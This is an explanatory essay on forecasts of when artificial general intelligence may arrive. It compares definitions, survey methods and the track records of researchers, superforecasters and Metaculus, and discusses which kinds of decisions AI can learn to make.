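# When artificial general intelligence might arrive, and what AI may be able to decide by 2031

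## What an AGI forecast says, and what makes a decision hard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at most intellectual work. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that could be used almost anywhere a human mind would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Forecasts of AGI's arrival now range from next year to the next century.

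An arrival date for AGI leaves out much of what people want to know. Picking a research project, diagnosing a patient, pricing a product and negotiating a treaty are all intellectual work, but there is no reason to expect AI to master them at the same speed. We therefore also need to ask which decisions AI will handle well or badly in the years around that date.

### What counts as AGI

Forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive are often predicting different events. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this wording leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a far more demanding definition, from a 2023 book by Mustafa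 Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, which requires AI to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities worth ten points each and deliberately leaves out motor skills and economic know-how.

Surveys need a more precise definition. The one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specifies how well the system must perform, on which work and how much of it, and at what price, and requires that customers be able to buy it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts dates for several milestones instead of one. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).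 A company would rather have a SAR working alone than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. TED-AI beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Definition | Standard to meet | Physical work | Cost limit | On sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, across ten cognitive abilities | Left out | None | Not required |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A 90th-percentile professional, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Left out | Five times the cost of human labour | Required |
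| "High-level machine intelligence", from a survey of AI researchers | Human workers, at every task | Included | Cheaper than people | Not required |
| TED-AI, from Lifland and colleagues | Top human experts, at virtually all intellectual tasks | Left out | None | Not required |

Small differences in wording can matter a good deal. The researchers' survey in the third row described machines that do every task "better and more cheaply" than people. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers charity, gives the phrase as "better or more cheaply". A machine that did a job better than a person but cost ten times as much would meet the second definition but not the first. 80,000 Hours also complains that the definition on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, is too strict because it requires general robotic ability, and too lax because a system could meet it without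 being able to run a long project or have a new scientific insight.

Whether an existing system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper tested this claim against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supported it. A definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and an economic definition could not settle the matter without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Forecast dates also depend on the definition, and they differed by decades in the researchers' survey.

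The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, argues that the term AGI is still useful, though some people conclude that it isn't. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan for walking through it, even though once there they could argue for an hour about whether they are inside yet. He prefers to forecast AI that brings civilisational change, such as a doubling of the global rate of technological progress. A reader of his essay objected that milestones like these are vague too. Ord agreed, but replied that precise milestones also have problems. For example, a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs ends up depending on the last 1%, which people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. Both are right. A vague milestone is useful for planning, but nobody can score the forecast afterwards.

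### Reading a forecast

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability across the possible dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI must arrive in one of five particular years.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 30% |
| 2030 | 25% | 55% |
| 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2045 | 15% | 90% |
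| 2080 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median is 2030, the year when the running total of the probabilities passes 50%. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is late in 2037. Moving the last 10% of the probability from 2080 to 2180 would push the mean back ten years without changing the mode or the median, which is why forecasters usually report medians. The mean also has no finite value if there is any chance that AGI never comes.

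This forecaster is also 70% confident that 2028 will pass without AGI, although no other year is more likely. Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By Ord's reading, the most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%, and the median was 2030. The middle 80% of the distribution stretched from 2027 to beyond 2050. A newspaper could have reported any of those years as the prediction.

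Kokotajlo's group published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025, when his median was already 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median and reported the difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects them. The group's forecasts had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied, and by November 2026 they had moved sharply earlier again.

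Many forecasts also carry a condition. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such a date is an estimate of how fast the technology could arrive if nobody chose to hold it back. A forecast of what will happen must also include the chance that somebody does. Suppose the table above is a no-slowdown forecast, and the forecaster sees a 30% chance that governments or companies slow the work. If they do, the chance of AGI drops to 10% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. The overall chance by 2030 is then 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 10%, or 41.5%, and by 2035 it is 64.5%. The median moves from 2030 to 2035, although the forecaster's opinion of the technology has not changed. The condition is especially important for Lifland and colleagues because they urge the industry to pause, and so hope their own assumption proves false.

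Other conditions are easier to miss. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 as the year by which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, and gave an 80% chance that it does. Anyone who holds both views gives only a 40% chance that it happens by 2050, so their unconditional median is later, between 2050 and 2065.

### The parts of a decision

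A decision has four parts: predicting what each option would lead to, valuing those outcomes, acting, and learning from the result. Each can go wrong on its own. A baker thinking of opening a second shop might predict an even chance of gaining £200,000 or losing £100,000, an average gain of £50,000. But if the loss would also force her to close her first shop, she may sensibly refuse, and a better forecast wouldn't settle the matter, because it depends on what she wants. If she goes ahead, she still has to find the right street and hire the right manager. Two years later she will know how the second shop did, but she can't know how she would have done without it.

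People under pressure sometimes consider one option at a time instead of comparing several like this. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes Klein's research on fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan by recognizing the situation. They predicted how the plan would go by imagining it, then carried it out if it seemed to work, adjusted it if it had a flaw, and moved on to another only if they could not fix it. The method worked well because they could draw on more than a decade of real and imagined fires.

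Most important decisions also come in sequences, where an early choice changes what is possible later. A chess player who gives up a knight may not benefit until fifteen moves later, and then has to work out which moves led to the benefit. Errors also build up, so someone who gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a twenty-step plan only about 36% of the time.

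Reinforcement learning is the main way of training AI for such sequences. The system tries actions, a scoring rule grades the results, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high scores more likely. Over many attempts, credit for a good result spreads back to the early moves that made it possible. Developers use this method to train agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with the help of tools. The method requires a very large number of attempts and a score for each, which are seldom available in ordinary life. It also requires people to decide in advance what counts as a good outcome when they write the scoring rule.

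### What makes judgement learnable

Judgement means choosing or estimating well where no rule determines the answer. Klein, who had long admired expert intuition, and Kahneman, who had long studied its mistakes, expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what will happen next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

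Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test did, though at first they could not explain how. Interviewers later helped them identify the signs they were using, some of which were not in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein say long-range political forecasting fails it too. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so spread the infection himself.

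Skill varies by task even within one profession. Auditors may be expert on accounts receivable but poor at detecting fraud. People cannot tell from their confidence where their skill ends, because a hunch feels the same whether or not it comes from skill. "Can AI do medicine?" is therefore too broad a question, and one has to ask about particular decisions.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about people, and tasks that are hard for people are not always harder for machines. The standard example is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult standard on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He argued that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had evolved only briefly, so the older skills feel effortless to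 us even though they are very complicated.

The pattern also appears outside robotics. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it earned all ten points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which every adult does daily. GPT-4 had scored zero on reasoning about unfamiliar problems and GPT-5 scored seven, so the paradox should not be treated as a fixed list of things machines cannot do. It does show that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, so it is better to examine the task's structure.

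In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) points out that some answers are far easier to check than to find. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but moments to verify. Other answers are harder to check than to find, such as a diet, which anyone can invent in a sentence but which takes years to test. Wei's proposed law is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He bases verifiability on five properties: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank answers from better to worse. Reinforcement learning needs a score to train on, and a quick, reliable check provides one. Preparation can make a task more checkable, as when programmers write thorough tests before anyone writes the code.

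Wei states his law more strongly than his evidence supports. He points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. But he also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so few of the existing benchmarks could have counted against his law. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later provided better support, reporting that AI often succeeds at very large software engineering jobs when the results are easy to check.

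Checkable outcomes are also not enough for learning. Anyone can check the next day whether a share went up, and repeat this millions of times, but there may still be almost nothing to learn from the results. Wei's law covers this only through its proviso that the task be possible to solve, which is the half of the problem that Kahneman and Klein's first condition addresses.

### Five questions to put to a decision

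Put together, these accounts suggest five questions about any decision that someone might hand to AI.

1. Is feedback quick? A weather forecaster learns by the next evening. A company choosing where to build a factory waits years, and by then the market that made the choice good or bad has changed.

2. Can the outcome be checked? Sometimes the result is plain but its cause is not, as with a patient who would have recovered anyway. Sometimes half the results are missing: a bank sees which of its borrowers default and never finds out about the applicants it turned away.

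3. Can practice be simulated? A chess program can play itself millions of times because the rules of chess are the whole of its world. Nobody can rerun the first year of a business. A simulated market can stand in for it, but skill learned there transfers only as far as the simulation is faithful.

4. Does an opponent adapt? A fire does not study the fire brigade. A rival, a fraudster or an enemy general does look for the habits of whoever is deciding, and yesterday's reliable cue becomes today's trap. This makes judgement harder without ruling out skill: Kahneman and Klein count both poker and warfare as regular enough to reward it.

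5. Do people agree on the goal? In chess they do. Over a prison sentence or the terms of a peace they do not, and then there is no agreed score to train on. A system can predict every consequence correctly and still choose what many people think is wrong.

The answers are matters of degree, and a good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. In chess, the opponent adapts (the fourth question), but a program that can simulate the game can also simulate the opponent (the third). War also has an opponent who adapts, but no program can simulate war in the same way.

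Unfavourable answers also count against human judges, who are the realistic alternative. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65. Most of the tasks were noisy, and neither experts nor formulas predicted well. The formulas did better because they picked up weak cues and applied them consistently, while a clinician shown the same file twice may give two different answers. But building a formula requires a stock of similar past cases, a reliable measure of the outcome, and some assurance that conditions won't change and make the formula obsolete.

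## Surveys of researchers and forecasters, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Several organisations have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters to predict AI timelines, and some of their answers are now old enough to check. Few people in either group both work on AI and practise forecasting.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The October 2023 survey received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The 2016 and 2022 surveys included researchers from only two of those conferences.

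The team randomly assigned each respondent one of two questions about human-level AI. One group of 1,714 people estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other group, of 774, estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The team told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. The table shows the year by which the pooled answers gave each outcome a 50% chance.

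| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace's team collected the 2024 figures that December but did not publish them until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Reviews from before then, such as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), give 2047 as the latest result. The 2024 respondents had not seen any of the AI systems of 2025 or 2026.

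The expected date has changed less over the years than the expected wait. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the median date given for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was between 2040 and 2050. Researchers surveyed in 2024 gave much the same date, but by then it was 18 years away instead of about 30. In Grace's series of surveys, nearly all the change came after the summer of 2022, with the largest part in the next twelve months, when ChatGPT appeared.

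The gap between the last two columns, which was 69 years in 2023, is harder to explain, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The questions differed slightly. Only the "tasks" version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the "occupations" version, people first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may well have led them to give a later date.

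The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objects that the two dates together describe a very odd world, in which machines do everything better than people, including AI research, but a couple of human generations pass before they can do every job. Different people answered the two questions, so no single respondent need believe this. But respondents were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and most of the gap must come from the wording.

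Asking a question in reverse also changes the answer. Half the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years for each. The other half were given three periods and estimated the probabilities. On the "tasks" question, the median answer in the first group was 20 years for a 50% chance. In the second group it was only a 30% chance within 20 years, and 50% within 40. Psychologists call this a framing effect. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suspects that many respondents, who work on things like computer vision or robot arms, had never thought about the matter in these terms. If they made up an answer on the spot, small changes of wording could easily sway it.

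Critics often complain that people with strong views were more likely to reply to the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that the team paid respondents, and that 95% of those who answered one question in 2023 reached the end. About 15% of the people invited took part, and the team looked up details of those who had not. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner than others. In the 2024 round, when the response rate fell to 10%, Grace's team also thought that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Having too few researchers with first degrees from Asia makes the survey's dates slightly too late, and having too few company staff probably does too,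 but neither effect looks large compared with a framing effect of twenty years.

### Turning the answers into one curve

Each respondent supplies only three points, so the analysts have to fill in the rest. For each person, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail to the right, whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. Write Fᵢ(t) for the chance that respondent i's curve gives to arrival by year t. The pooled curve for n respondents is then the plain average:

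F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It need not be anybody's own answer, as three imaginary researchers show.

| | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2047 | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Ben | 10% | 45% | 85% |
| Chloe | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| Mean | 27% | 50% | 70% |
| Median | 10% | 45% | 85% |

The mean reaches 50% in 2047, but Anna's median date is before 2035 and Chloe's is after 2070. The early part of the mean curve depends heavily on the few people who, like Anna, expect AI soon. In 2023 the pooled curve gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027. That figure is an average across many researchers who saw almost no chance and some who saw a large one.

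In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to find out how much these choices matter. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points a respondent gave, and the fitted curve often misstates their answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the pooled result barely changed.

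Other choices changed the forecast a great deal. Adamczewski took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, and merged the "tasks" and "occupations" answers into one forecast. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore give a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, and Adamczewski found that people quote 2047 far more often than 2116. He is not confident that the median is better than the mean. Averaging the years themselves is plainly worse. The mean answer for how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation was 784,000 years, because a few people had typed in enormous numbers.

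Adamczewski recommends reporting the spread of opinion along with any date. When asked, in effect, how likely full automation was by 2048, a quarter of the researchers said less than 1% and another quarter said more than 60%. That disagreement is arguably the survey's most reliable finding, because it remains whichever curve is fitted to the answers, while the headline date can move by decades.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

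The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed a standing group in waves since the summer of 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 experts who answered that wave were computer scientists. The rest were 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people whose past predictions of world events rank among the most accurate.

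Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included the question on AGI. The question's definition of AGI is among the most demanding in use, because AI must outdo strong professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI reached only 85% in a single occupation, it would not meet the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, so any delay in recognising it makes the forecast date later.

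The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances are roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2047.

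The experts expect AI to have large effects even if it falls short of this definition. The institute asked them to rate AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, as a "technology of the century". They gave another 35% to the two levels above that, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. But they put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%. Many of them must think AI could change society as much as agriculture did while still failing the AGI test in some professions.

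Answers on the impact scale also rose. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' answers rose about twice as much as the experts', and the two groups ended up close together. The public's answers hardly changed.

In answer to another Wave 8 question, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people better at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 36.9% of the public agreed, and 39% of the public expected people to get worse. For problem-solving, 72.7% of experts expected improvement. These answers are about how well people will make decisions, not how well AI will. Someone could expect AI to give excellent advice and still expect the people who rely on it to become worse at deciding alone.

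Wave 9, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, turned to catastrophes, cybercrime and the weakening of democracies.

### Metaculus, and why the groups disagree

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site that scores forecasts once the answer is known. Its combined forecast gives more weight to people who have been right before. In March 2026 the forecast date for "strong AGI" was around November 2033, according to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026). To meet the question's definition, according to Alexander, one system must answer expert-level questions on any subject, pass a programming interview, assemble a Lego set, pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation) and explain its choices. These requirements do not include doing a whole job.

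Metaculus has forecast AI with some success, though less than on other subjects. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared its forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula that predicts from how often something has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on a standard forecasting score across all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI.

The main forecasts fit in one table.

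| Who | When asked | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
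| Metaculus users | By March 2026 | One system passes a set of tests | Late 2033 |

The dates differ partly because the forecasts define the event differently. Metaculus has the easiest target and the earliest date. But definitions can't explain why the LEAP experts gave a later date than the researchers did on the "tasks" question. Unlike LEAP's question, that one includes physical work, so definitions alone should make LEAP's date earlier. The LEAP experts also answered 16 months after the researchers, following a run of rapid progress.

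Other differences must outweigh these. The researchers judged what would be technically feasible, while LEAP's experts judged what would be on sale and widely recognised. Most LEAP experts are economists, policy researchers or people in industry, who may give more thought to obstacles outside the laboratory. The forecasts were also pooled differently, and a mean curve gives more influence to a minority who expect AI soon. People on Metaculus choose which questions to answer, and those who choose AI questions may follow the field because they already expect a lot from it. None of these sources measures how much each difference contributes.

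One survey shows how much a lenient definition of AGI can change the forecast. Cybernews, a technology publication, questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, about two-thirds thought AGI would exist by 2031 at the latest. Even so, 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much.

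### How the forecasts have done since 2016

Alexander graded the first of Grace's surveys in 2023. In 2016 the researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as translating as well as an amateur or folding laundry. Of those he could grade, they had predicted six too early and six too late. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2023, which was exactly right. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

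The forecasts from the 2022 round, which used the same questions, were much less accurate. Nine milestones had happened by the time Alexander graded the forecasts, all earlier than expected, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some of the nine had happened before the researchers answered. For example, an AI had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Judges ruled that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five more, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

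Alexander suggests that the researchers surveyed in 2016 were partly lucky, because people pick a distance that sounds reasonable and keep to it. He cites Platt's law, the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Between 2016 and 2022 the median milestone date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if researchers had kept to the same distance. If people always say a milestone is six years away and it happens in 2023, the forecast made in 2016 will be off by one year and the forecast made in 2022 by five.

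Experienced forecasters also did badly on AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

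On the tournament's questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts had given them 24.6%. *The 9.7 Percent*, from You On AI Field Guide, attributes the superforecasters' low figure to their use of base rates, which usually works well for them. They estimate how fast something will change from how fast it changed in the past, and AI's progress before 2022 was a poor guide to its progress afterwards.

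Later groups repeated the mistake. The research group AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). One question was about FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

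### Todd's scoring of the last 18 months

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) provides the widest recent comparison. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a stake in the result. But he also grades his own forecasts, and reports that when he was wrong, he was usually too cautious.

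| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

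Todd made his two benchmark forecasts as a member of LEAP, and on both he was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, people would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months.

He gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the new trend and the old one. The faster trend continued. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who saw a score rise from 2% to 4% and expected the next step to add another two points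 would forecast far too low.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high.

### The mathematics nobody expected so soon

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. In Grace's December 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of that kind was about 2054. In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040, AIgazine reports. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%.

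OpenAI announced the first solution on 8 September 2026. The problem was whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's system proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed at a point within a finite time. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, by Metz, reports that the work took 88 hours and about 10,000 AI agents. OpenAI's researchers helped by carrying ideas from one group of agents to another. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every line, according to *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

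That month the mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky predicted that most of the remaining problems would fall within five to ten years. In RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* he added that he would gladly drink champagne to his mistake if they all fell before New Year. The next one fell about ten weeks later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians regarded it as the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but has said that Claude pulled far ahead of him towards the end. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the language's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib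 communities, 2026).

A single early success would not discredit a forecast of 20% by 2030, since one such forecast in five should come true. A median of 2054 is harder to defend, because two of the problems were solved within two years of the survey. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written after the first of the two proofs, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. He complains that people now treat each such event as something nobody had ever doubted, then choose a harder achievement as the warning sign.

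### Forecasts that came too early

Other forecasts were too optimistic, a problem that dates back to the field's beginnings. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 hoped to make great progress on machine intelligence in one summer. According to ABC Money, people in the field joked for decades afterwards that AGI was always twenty years away.

The website AI Forecast Ledger grades the most prominent public predictions about AI. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11, of which it had settled five by 4 September 2026. Four of those had missed, and the one success was the forecast of the olympiad gold medal.

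Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Radiologists are still at work today. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, but GPT-5, one of that year's strongest models, could not store new long-term memories when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger also counts both of these forecasts as misses.

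These four forecasts failed in different ways. Hinton's advice depended on machines reading images well, hospitals trusting them, and radiologists having little else to do. Amodei's and Altman's forecasts concerned things that were already under way and were wrong mainly about timing, which fits Todd's rule about company leaders. Musk's forecast set such a broad standard that a single missing ability was enough to make it wrong, and forecasts of AGI have the same weakness.

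### Whether the underestimates will continue

Since 2022, most surveys and panels have expected too little of AI, and several well-known individuals have expected too much. Part of this contrast comes from when people score the forecasts. A forecast that something will happen around 2054 can prove too late at any time before then, but it can't prove too early until 2054 has passed. Anyone who grades long-range forecasts after a year or two will therefore find mostly underestimates. Bold claims with short deadlines have the opposite problem, because they fail if nothing has happened by the deadline. AI Forecast Ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be of this kind.

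Alexander's grading of the 2022 survey shows the effect. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so none of the forecasts could yet have proved too early. A fairer test is to count the milestones that arrived at dates to which the researchers gave less than a 10% chance. If their probabilities had been sound, only about three of the 32 milestones should have done so, but eight did. The researchers did underestimate the pace of progress, though less consistently than nine out of nine suggests.

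Those eight were also not independent, since ChatGPT alone accounted for at least four. The recent misses are not independent either. The olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems are all mathematics, and programming tests, like mathematics, have answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, for the reasons behind Wei's law. A forecaster who underestimated that method would have missed on all of these questions, so counting them as a dozen separate errors exaggerates the evidence for a general bias.

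However, the same error recurs across different people and years. Conference researchers made it in 2022 and 2024, superforecasters in 2022, and the LEAP panel in 2025. It affected forecasts of revenue and the share of work done with AI's help, as well as benchmarks. It also persisted after forecasters had seen it happen. In wave 8, the median expert predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of 2026, and a new model came within half an hour of that figure before the survey closed. But Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025, which suggests that people can learn to avoid the error.

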